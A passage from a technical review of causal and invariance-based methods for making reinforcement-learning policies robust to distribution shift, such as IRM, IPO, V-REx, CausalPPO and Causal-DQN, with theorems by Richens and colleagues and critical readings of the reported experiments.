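Saengkyongam and colleagues applied the method to HeartSteps, a 42-day trial in which a phone app sent 37 adults walking suggestions at times picked at random from those each person had chosen. They treated each of the 27 people who had used the app as a separate environment, with about 160 decisions per person, and used the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour as the reward. Four features could influence whether a suggestion helped: the time of day, the person's location, how much their activity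 at that time had recently varied, and how often they used the app.

No set of these features passed the test for full invariance, so the 2021 method would have had no set to use. Five sets passed the test for effect-invariance, none of which included app use, whose relation to the benefit apparently differed from person to person.

The researchers then held out one person at a time, trained on the other 26, and compared an effect-invariant policy with one that used all four features. They could not send new suggestions because the trial was over, so they fitted a model to the held-out person's data and used it to simulate how many steps that person would take after each choice. The effect-invariant policy did better for 17 of the 27 people (p = 0.008).

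The average improvement was slight. A count of 17 out of 27 is unremarkable by itself, since a fair coin would give at least that many heads about one time in eight. The low p-value comes from a test that also uses the sizes of the differences. It suggests that the policy's gains tended to be larger than its losses, but the outcomes were simulated and relied on a linear model of the treatment's effect.

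### What a robust agent must have learned

The argument so far goes from causal structure to robustness. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) goes in the other direction, proving that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low under a sufficiently wide range of shifts. If its decisions are optimal under every shift, they determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its reward. If its regret is at most $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximation, which may miss weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

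The proof shows how an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions alone. Let $\Delta(\sigma)$ be the expected advantage of one decision over another under a shift $\sigma$. The outsider presents the agent with a mixture in which shift $\sigma_1$ occurs with probability $q$ and shift $\sigma_2$ otherwise, and varies $q$ until the agent changes its decision. At that point,

$$q\,\Delta(\sigma_1) + (1-q)\,\Delta(\sigma_2) = 0$$

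If the change comes at $q = 0.2$, the advantage under $\sigma_1$ must be four times as large as under $\sigma_2$ and have the opposite sign. With enough comparisons of this kind and knowledge of the reward function, one can work out how the environment's variables influence one another, including some the agent cannot observe.

The assumptions are strong:

- The agent must cope with every local intervention on every environment variable, and with every mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object by a set distance.
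- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told falls under the theorem too.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. Otherwise, one fixed rule would suffice and there would be nothing to learn.
- The agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that determine its reward. A diagnosis fits this description, but a robot's movements do not.

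There are also exceptions for finely balanced environments, in which a variable affects only the spread of the reward and never its average.

The last assumption in the list excludes most of reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect that it mainly simplifies the proofs. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) cite their earlier paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. "Mediation" here means that decisions affect the reward through the environment. The planning paper assumes the agent already has a causal model and covers how to plan with it. They prove that a planner can track its uncertainty about both the current state and the shift, and still use standard algorithms for planning with incomplete information. The paper has no experiments.

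### What a general agent must have learned

In a later paper, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replace new environments with new goals. The agent stays in one environment and receives instructions such as "reach state A, then state B". If it can carry out sequences of up to $n$ such steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, its choices determine the probability $P$ of every transition from one state to another. The error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ is at most

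$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability one half and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.11 when $n = 50$ and 0.03 when $n = 500$. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model. An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes can act optimally without having learned anything about the probabilities.

The proof again relies on forced choices. An outsider offers the agent two sequences of events, and the agent's action reveals which is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues tried this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

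This theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, which rules out the hidden variables that made causal structure useful in the worked example. A model of transitions also contains less causal information than the 2024 theorem requires. If two features of a warehouse always change at the same moment, a robot could predict both and carry out every instruction without knowing whether one causes the other. It would need to know this only if someone intervened on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

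### Why these theorems do not support a causal penalty

Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well across many shifts or goals, and show what it must have learned. They hold whether the agent became robust through a causal penalty or through ordinary training on varied environments, so they give no reason to prefer the penalty.

Training may not supply the causal knowledge an agent needs. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If two causal graphs fit the data equally well but imply different best actions after a shift, no training method can guarantee low regret under both. A penalty might happen to favour the right graph, but that information would come from the designer's assumptions.

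They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under any known shift. But a penalty that discourages a policy from using certain features does not provide such a model. In the worked example, an agent that had the model and knew the value of $g$ would use $X_1$ in both environments where it is informative, reversing its interpretation when $g$ changed from 1 to −1, and would earn 0.98 in each. A penalty that removed $X_1$ would produce the policy that earns 0.80, and more data would not remove its regret of 0.18 in those environments. That regret may be worth accepting for a policy that cannot tell which environment it is in. The agent in the theorem avoids it because it knows how the unstable feature works and when it has changed.

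## Penalising differences between training environments

A camera image has too many subsets of pixels to test each one for invariance, so several methods compare environments during training instead. Designers collect experience in several environments, label it by environment, and penalise the network when what it has learned fits some environments better than others. They don't need a causal graph or a list of suspicious features.

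Researchers developed the best-known of these methods in 2019 and 2020, mainly for prediction. The main tests on policies also date from 2020.

### One predictor that is best in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a predictor into two parts. The first, $\Phi$, turns the input into features, and the second, $w$, turns the features into a prediction. Let $R_e$ be the risk, meaning the average error in environment $e$. In the form that Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the method minimises the average of $R_e(w \circ \Phi)$ over the training environments, subject to

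$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

The constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best one in every environment. Suppose the network predicts reward and $\Phi$ keeps only the robot's distance from the lamp. The best $w$ predicts a reward near the lamp in the warehouse where the lamp hangs over the dock, but no reward near it in the warehouse where it hangs at the opposite end. No single $w$ is best in both warehouses, so $\Phi$ has to discard the distance from the lamp.

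This problem is hard to solve directly, because every candidate $\Phi$ needs a further optimisation in each environment. The usual approximation, IRMv1, holds $w$ at 1 and penalises a slope:

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

The slope shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment $e$, and it is zero when neither would.

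Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this condition is too weak. In their example, a model predicts a label of 1 or −1 from two clues, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in another and 10 per cent in the test environment. The truly invariant predictor uses shape alone and outputs 0.8 or −0.8.

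To see how colour gets past the penalty, let the predictor output $a$ when both clues point to 1, and $b$ when shape points to 1 and colour to −1, with the signs reversed in the mirror-image cases. If colour is wrong with probability $c$, the slope is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8c)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8c)\,b^2 = (0.9 - c)\,a + (c - 0.1)\,b$$

Ignoring colour ($a = b = 0.8$) satisfies this for every $c$, but so does $a \approx 0.96$ with $b \approx 0.29$, which relies on colour heavily. Both sides are linear in $c$, so any pair that passes in two environments passes in all of them, and adding more environments of this kind cannot expose it. The method then prefers the second solution because its average training error is lower:

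| Predictor | Error where colour is right 80% of the time | 75% | 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape alone | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariant risk minimisation with a linear $w$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the same label for every input and differ only in their confidence, so a policy that used only the label would perform equally well with any of them. A policy that also used the confidence to weigh its options could do worse than after ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues add that the method is very sensitive to sampling, because a predictor that is invariant in the full population may not look invariant in a finite data set.

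Rosenfeld and colleagues found a second limitation, which is that the method needs enough training environments. They studied a model in which the input is a mixture of stable and unstable features, and gave the learner unlimited data from each environment. When the mixing is linear, the method finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. If there are not, it relies on unstable features. With ten independent misleading cues, for example, the method would need at least eleven training warehouses.

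When the mixing is nonlinear, as in a camera image, even this guarantee no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor in training. In a sufficiently different environment, however, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all inputs. If the unstable correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that the penalty does little to rule out this predictor, not that training would find it. Their results extend to several related penalties, including V-REx, described below. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance, and proposed applying the penalty to artificially diversified environments.

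### Giving each environment its own policy

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) carry the idea over to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, or IPO. They look for features on which one policy earns the highest return in every training environment at once. Instead of penalising a slope, they give each of the $n$ training environments its own policy $\pi^d$, and the agent always acts on the average:

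$$\pi^{\text{av}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{d=1}^{n} \pi^{d}$$

The algorithm trains the policies in turn. In the first environment, the agent acts on the average policy, and PPO adjusts only $\pi^1$ to raise the return there. It then recomputes the average and adjusts only $\pi^2$ in the second environment, and continues through the environments in rounds. Training has converged when changing any one policy alone cannot raise the return in its environment. Under mild technical conditions, these equilibria are the invariant policies. The algorithm can also learn $\Phi$, but Sonar and colleagues found little benefit in this and usually gave the policies the raw observations.

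Their first test was a linear regulator, a standard control problem in which the agent must steer a 20-number state towards zero at low cost. The agent observed the full state in scrambled form, together with 1,000 distractor numbers that also depended on the state, but by a different rule in each environment. The table gives the average cost in a new environment. Lower is better, and a policy with direct access to the state would have a cost of 32.1.

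| Method | 2 training environments | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 97.7 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| The same with a two-layer policy | 86.2 | 75.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 64.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

IPO did better with three environments than ordinary training did with ten. But with five environments, the two-layer policy, which has no causal component, achieved about half of IPO's improvement. With only 100 distractors, it beat IPO, scoring 36.3 (lower is better) against 42.5 for IPO and 38.5 for the version of IPO that learned $\Phi$.

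In the second test, an agent in a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. Both methods averaged 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, PPO averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten seeds, while IPO averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference in means is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that IPO performs better on average. The reduction in variance across seeds is much clearer, and it matters to anyone who can train only once. Because the test used only one held-out colour, it can't measure variance across conditions.

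The third test does allow a rough estimate. A simulated robot learned to open doors whose hinges had friction of 0 or 0.1, then met much stiffer ones. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds:

| Hinge friction in the test | PPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 96.6 | 99.0 |
| 1.2 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| 1.3 | 89.8 | 93.8 |
| 1.4 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| 1.5 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

IPO scored about three points higher than PPO across the five conditions (a mean of 91.4 against 88.4) and had the better worst case, but it barely reduced the variation between conditions, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points against 6.8. Even the higher mean is uncertain, because at the highest friction the standard deviation across seeds was about 13 points for both methods. The scores for each condition are also averages over seeds, so they can't show how much each trained policy varied.

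The robots differed more in technique than in score. IPO learned to hook the handle on all five seeds. PPO did so on one, pushed with the outside of the hook on three, and mixed the two on the fifth. Pushing works at low friction but is less reliable on a stiff door. Hooking probably generalises better, but a stiff door is harder to open whatever features the policy uses.

### Keeping the causes of later rewards

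A method that looks only for causes of the immediate reward can discard features a policy needs. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting the return also requires their speeds, which determine where the cart and pole will be next.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) addresses this for families of environments that share the same states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes. Each environment is a Block MDP, which means that its state is hidden but every observation reveals the state that produced it. Repainted shelves would fit this description. It would exclude a wet floor, which changes the dynamics, and shelves that block the view of the dock, since observations would no longer reveal the full state.

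They prove that keeping the reward's causal ancestors (its causes, their causes, and so on) is enough in such a family. For a short list of features with linear relationships, they find the ancestors by repeating the invariance test of Peters and colleagues. They first use it to find the causes of the reward, then the causes of each of those, and stop when they find no new ones. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of features.

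For images, Zhang and colleagues train an encoder whose output must predict the next observation and the reward. They also train a second network to identify from this output which environment the image came from, and train the encoder to make that identification fail. On a simulated running robot with two background colours in training, the resulting model predicted outcomes against new backgrounds more accurately than one trained on pooled data. It also beat invariant risk minimisation, which they found "very brittle to tune".

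Hiding the environment can also hide features that the robot needs. If the dock is usually on the left in one warehouse and on the right in another, its position helps to identify the warehouse, so training pushes the encoder to blur that position. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which is that methods forcing features to have the same distribution everywhere go wrong when the outcome is more common in some environments than in others.

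### Making the errors equal

Krueger and colleagues penalise differences in the errors themselves. Their method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \ldots, R_m(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $m$ is the number of training environments. With $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, the method gives up accuracy to make the errors more equal, even if that means doing worse in the easiest environment.

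Arjovsky and colleagues' main demonstration uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a network must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They coloured each digit red or green and mislabelled some, so that shape predicts the label correctly at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts it correctly 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

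A simplified calculation shows why $\beta$ must be large. If risk is the fraction of mistakes, a rule that uses only colour has risks of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, with a sum of 0.3 and a variance of 0.0025. A rule that uses only shape has a risk of 0.25 in both, with a sum of 0.5 and no variance. The shape rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective only if $0.0025\beta$ exceeds 0.2, so $\beta$ must be above 80. The networks minimise a different error measure, so this threshold is only illustrative, but large weights are normal. In one search, Krueger and colleagues tried values from 100 to 1,000,000.

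| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the worst training error | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Minimising the worst training error fails because colour's worst risk in training, 0.2, is still lower than the 0.25 for shape. V-REx instead penalises differences between the training environments, because larger differences may follow. The 68.7 per cent is limited evidence, because the data set was built to contain exactly the kind of unstable cue that these methods target, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results in this comparison came from tuning on the test set.

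They also prove that equal risks across environments guarantee the causal coefficients under certain conditions. The predictor must be linear and observe every cause of the outcome, and the environments must include three different interventions on every feature. Ten features would require thirty interventions, which few companies could arrange.

The strength of the penalty is hard to choose because $\beta$ has no obvious meaning. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance with the standard deviation and minimises the mean risk plus $\lambda$ standard deviations, so $\lambda$ sets how much worse than average an environment the designers want to guard against. The colour rule has a mean risk of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In an environment two standard deviations worse than average, its risk would be 0.25, the same as that of the shape rule,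 so the objective favours shape once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

Results also depend on when the penalty is applied. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned anything useful, the network can satisfy it by making the same prediction for every input. Once the network has memorised the training data, its errors are near zero in every training environment, so there is little difference left to penalise.

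### When equal errors are the wrong target

V-REx assumes that a good predictor makes equally large errors in every environment. This fails when one environment is less predictable than another, and the penalty can then select the wrong features entirely. Krueger and colleagues demonstrate this with three variables:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := wX_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := vY + N_2$$

$X_1$ causes the outcome $Y$, $X_2$ is a consequence of it, and the $N$ terms are independent noise. A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has an average squared error of

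$$\big(a + w(bv - 1)\big)^2 \sigma_1^2 + (bv - 1)^2 \sigma_Y^2 + b^2 \sigma_2^2$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the corresponding noise. If the environments differ only in $\sigma_2^2$, the errors are equal only when $b = 0$. Minimising what remains gives $a = w$, which is the causal predictor. If they differ only in $\sigma_Y^2$, the errors are equal only when $b = 1/v$. The best $a$ is then zero, and the predictor uses the consequence and ignores the cause.

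Suppose that power cuts make charging less reliable in one training warehouse, and that the robot has a light that comes on when it is charging. A V-REx penalty on reward prediction could favour the light over the dock's position. The light predicts the reward well but doesn't help the robot decide where to drive.

In one set of simulations with unequal noise in the outcome, the mean squared error in the weights on the non-causal variables was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for invariant risk minimisation. Invariant risk minimisation does better because its criterion is that the best prediction be the same in every environment, which can hold even when the errors differ. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting each environment's outcome variance from its risk, but this did not solve the problem and worsened results where V-REx had worked.

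Applying the same penalty directly to returns would cause a similar problem when environments differ in difficulty. For example, a robot might need at least 20 steps to reach the dock in a short hall and 40 in a long one. With a discount factor of 0.99, its best returns are 0.82 and 0.67. If the risk is the negative of the return, any $\beta$ above about 13 makes it worthwhile for the robot to waste time in the short hall. At $\beta = 100$, it would delay docking there until about step 37, for a return of 0.69. Across-condition variance would fall almost to zero, but the robot would be slower in the short hall and no faster in the long one.

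### What the control experiments measured

Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx on two simulated control tasks: walker_walk, in which a two-legged robot has to walk, and finger_spin, in which a robotic finger spins an object. They added noise to the state that the agent observed, then appended a copy of one or two of the state's original, noise-free numbers, multiplied by a factor of 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test. The agent has reason to rely on the copy because it has no noise, but the copy's relation to the reward changes with the factor.

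The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC) and an extra network that predicted the next three rewards. Krueger and colleagues chose the strength and timing of the penalty on a different task, cartpole_swingup, which is fairer than tuning on the test environment. They then averaged ten runs on each of the other two tasks. V-REx outperformed ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation on both, which suggests that its handling of changed inputs outweighed its weakness with unequal noise.

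The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper presents these results only as curves with standard errors and gives no final returns. The experiment also used only one test factor, so it did not measure how much returns varied across test conditions. Testing each policy with factors of −1, 0, 3 and 5, for example, would have given four average returns per policy from which to calculate a variance.

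Zhang and colleagues used the same factors on cartpole_swingup, with ten seeds. Their method had a much smaller generalisation gap than SAC trained on pooled data or SAC with invariant risk minimisation. This result is also limited by its single test factor, and a small gap is useful only if the policy also performs well in training.

Invariant risk minimisation did better in another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a network learned to imitate an expert from a fixed data set. They suggest that the fixed data may have helped. In reinforcement learning, the data change whenever the policy does, so a difference in error between two warehouses may exist only because the robot has explored one of them less.

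Newer tests of these penalties on policies are hard to find, and recent papers with similar names may be about something else. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, penalises variation in the return within a single environment. In a small grid with a risky region, a moderate penalty reduced this variation with little effect on the average return. This kind of penalty is useful for avoiding occasional disasters, but it would not stop a robot from following the lamp because it does not compare environments.

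### Comparisons with ordinary training

Penalties that work on purpose-built problems have rarely improved on ordinary training elsewhere. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a suite of image-recognition tests with strict rules for choosing settings, and found that no method reliably beat ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on four of its data sets, choosing the settings with held-back data from the training environments. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

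| Method | ColoredMNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The last three data sets contain ordinary images from several sources or in several styles. V-REx scored between 0.8 points below and 0.5 points above ordinary training. Even on ColoredMNIST, its advantage was only 0.1 points, down from more than 50 in the earlier test. Ordinary training scored 17.1 per cent in that test and 52.0 here, so the two tests differ in more than how the researchers chose the settings. But settings clearly do matter a great deal. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings on harder variants of Colored MNIST. In the most difficult cases, V-REx did better than guessing with between 2 and 24 per cent of the combinations, while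 invariant risk minimisation did not do so with any.

The penalties might fail simply because they don't find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* by choosing the causal features themselves. They used 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several groups or places. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, but put obesity in a wider "arguably causal" set because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight.

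In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, in both the original and new domains. The drop in accuracy between domains, the study's closest measure of variance across conditions, was no smaller for the causal models. Adding known consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation usually performed about as well as standard models trained on one of the two causal feature sets.

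Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory. They conclude that data of this kind rarely meet its assumptions, and that supporters of causal methods should produce real data sets on which the methods succeed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that Nastl and Hardt's study did not test stable causes. They examined the three data sets with the largest gaps between models using only the features labelled causal and models using every feature. Many of the features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many other features that relation barely changed. Either the labels were wrong or hidden variables were distorting the relationships, so it is unsurprising that the models using every feature did better.

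They also simulated a case that favours causes:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ is a list of features treated as non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all the features performed better when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test, and the model that used only $x$ performed better when $s$ became −1. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent, the squared error beyond the noise is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ for the model with all the features and $s^2$ for the causal model. The causal model therefore performs better once $s$ falls below one half, when the unstable link has lost more than half its training strength.

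The reply explains the result convincingly but offers engineers little reassurance. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner, and still selected "causes" whose relation to the outcome was unstable. A robotics team sorting features by judgement could easily do the same.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, accept that ordinary training often performs best on realistic benchmarks and give two reasons. The training environments usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict poorly where the model will operate. The paper's analysis covers linear regression in which the designers have several candidate sets of features and a few labelled examples from where the model will operate. If the best candidate's average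 error is lower than the others' by $\Delta$, the number of examples needed to identify it reliably is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$. With too few examples, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge. For a robot, this suggests collecting some experience in the new warehouse before deciding whether to discard a feature, though the same formula may not hold for policies.

### What to check before adding a penalty

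The designers can first check whether each possible proxy from their earlier tests relates to the reward differently in at least two training warehouses. Twenty warehouses that all have the lamp over the dock count as one environment for this purpose. If there are more independent cues than environments, the results of Rosenfeld and colleagues give good reason to expect that the policy will still rely on some of those cues despite the penalty.

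They should then check whether the environments are equally noisy, for example by training a separate reward predictor in each warehouse and comparing the errors that remain after long training. If these errors differ substantially, V-REx is a poor choice, and invariant risk minimisation is safer in this respect. A penalty on differences in returns needs the same check, using a separately trained policy for each warehouse, because the best achievable return may differ between them.

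The designers also have to choose the penalty's strength and timing without looking at the test environments. They can set aside one training warehouse for this, or tune on a different task as Krueger and colleagues did. Ordinary training on the pooled data should get the same tuning budget, as should simple changes such as the two-layer policy that did so well on the regulator. If the penalty outperforms these alternatives only after being tuned on results from the test warehouse, that warehouse is no longer a held-out condition.

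## Limiting the policy to causal features

A penalty discourages a policy from using the lamp, but designers who already know that the lamp is irrelevant can remove it from the observation. Other methods try to learn from experience which features matter, usually by building a causal graph of the environment. Unsurprisingly, there is strong evidence that removing a known distraction works. The evidence that an algorithm can find the distraction itself is more interesting but much weaker.

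### CausalPPO and a mask supplied in advance

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested removal in CartPole, where an agent earns one point for every step it keeps a pole upright, up to 500. The agent normally observes four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The researchers added eight more, which encoded the best action during training and turned into noise in the test. Ordinary PPO received all twelve. Their method, CausalPPO, is PPO with a mask that passes only the original four to the actor and the critic. These are the average returns with three different poles:

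| Pole | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test | PPO, training | PPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

When the shortcut broke, ordinary PPO lost at least 95 per cent of its return and did about as well as an agent that pushes at random. CausalPPO lost nothing. It is plain PPO without the eight extra numbers, and removing them leaves plain CartPole in both training and testing. Nothing the policy can observe changes between the two, so its scores must match apart from chance.

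The researchers also chose the mask themselves, knowing which numbers they had added. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the causes helps a great deal here, but not whether an algorithm could have found them. The setting was well suited to testing this, because the training data came from four domains, each with its own version of the shortcut, and the penalties on differences between environments need this kind of variation. However, the only baseline was PPO with all twelve numbers.

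With the heavy pole, CausalPPO scored 144 points less than ordinary PPO in training. Ordinary PPO's input encoded the best action, which may have made a difficult pole easier to learn, although it did not put ordinary PPO ahead with the other two poles. The gap may also be due to chance, since the paper's averages come from three to five seeds. For example, two perfect runs and one that scored 38 would average 346. The paper gives no measure of spread for the returns, so readers can't tell whether chance explains the gap. The paper's headline measure, the share of the drop in return that CausalPPO avoids, is 99.8 per cent for this pole and does not reflect the weaker training score.

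Ordinary PPO, the baseline, has the steadiest test scores because it fails every time. The standard deviation across the three poles is about 4 for ordinary PPO and 69 for CausalPPO. Each pole has its own training score, so presumably a separate policy was trained for each, and neither figure measures how much a single policy varies across conditions.

### Assuming a hidden influence in Atari games

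A mask like this requires designers to know which features are spurious. They can instead make the weaker assumption that something hidden, which they need not identify, may have influenced the data. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this idea to twelve Atari games, where a learner that sees only part of the screen learns from the play of a skilled demonstrator who sees all of it.

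In Pong, the learner can't see the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and unable to return it, so centre shots look better in the data than they really are. Li and colleagues assume a causal diagram in which a hidden variable may affect the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state at every step. Their method, Causal-DQN, doesn't try to identify this variable. It estimates the lowest value that each action could have, given the data:

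$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\bar{r} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\big]\Big) + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward that followed, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The first part uses the rewards observed when the demonstrator took action $a$, and the second assumes that $a$ would have earned $r_{\min}$ whenever the demonstrator did something else.

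Suppose the demonstrator plays to the centre 20 per cent of the time and wins all of those points, and plays to a corner the other 80 per cent and wins 60 per cent of those. A learner that treats these win rates as the effects of the shots will choose the centre. If a win counts 1, a loss counts 0 and later rewards are ignored, the lowest possible value is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the centre and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the corner, so Causal-DQN chooses the corner.

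Li and colleagues compared Causal-DQN with three versions of DQN, using five seeds and a million steps per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the twelve games. A DQN that played the masked games itself averaged 0.13, and two that learned from the demonstrator's data averaged 0.10 and 0.09. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, including Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a tunnelling animal. It scored 7,327 there to the demonstrator's 5,481, although it couldn't see the tunnel.

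The advantage is large, but it may not come from handling the hidden variable. The formula favours actions that the demonstrator took often, so it partly rewards imitation of a very good player. It also makes the learner pessimistic about actions missing from the data, as many methods for learning from recorded data do. None of the three baselines does either. A learner that only copied the demonstrator, or one with general-purpose pessimism, would have been a more informative comparison.

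To choose what to hide, the researchers found the parts of the screen that influenced the demonstrator's network and judged which ones a player could do without. They reasoned that a Pong player doesn't need to see the opponent's position because the computer opponent follows a fixed policy. The position might matter against a different opponent, but they didn't test this. Every evaluation used the same masked game as training, so the results concern learning from misleading data and don't show whether returns would stay steady if the game changed.

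### Learning a graph and breaking up the training data

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested learned structure under real shifts. In one of their driving tasks, traffic is heavy during the day and absent in the evening. Light and traffic both depend on hidden factors, such as the sun and people's daily routines, and neither causes the other. A policy trained on this pattern may drive badly in heavy evening traffic.

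Their method, RSC-SAC, creates the missing combinations artificially. It takes a recorded state $s_t$, picks one of its numbers at random, say number $i$, and replaces it with the same number from another recorded state $s_k$. It chooses the state that maximises

$$\frac{(s_t^i - s_k^i)^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} (s_t^j - s_k^j)^2}$$

This is a state that differs greatly in number $i$ but is otherwise similar. If $i$ is brightness, a busy daytime road becomes a busy road in the evening.

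A network then predicts the next state and reward in situations the agent has never met, using a causal graph that sets which current variables may influence which future ones. Links can only point forward in time, so learning the graph means deciding which links exist. With 12 state variables and 2 action variables, as in three of the driving tasks, there are 14 × 13 = 182 possible links. Training adjusts the links along with the rest of the network, and a penalty removes those that aren't needed for prediction. The SAC algorithm then trains the policy on a mixture of real and generated experience.

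Ding and colleagues built eight tasks and reversed the training pattern in each test. They scaled the scores so that 1 equals SAC's score in the training environment.

| Task | Training pattern, reversed in the test | SAC | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Traffic is heavy by day and absent in the evening | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.99 ± 0.11 |
| Behavior | The other driver is aggressive | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.09 |
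| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.83 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |
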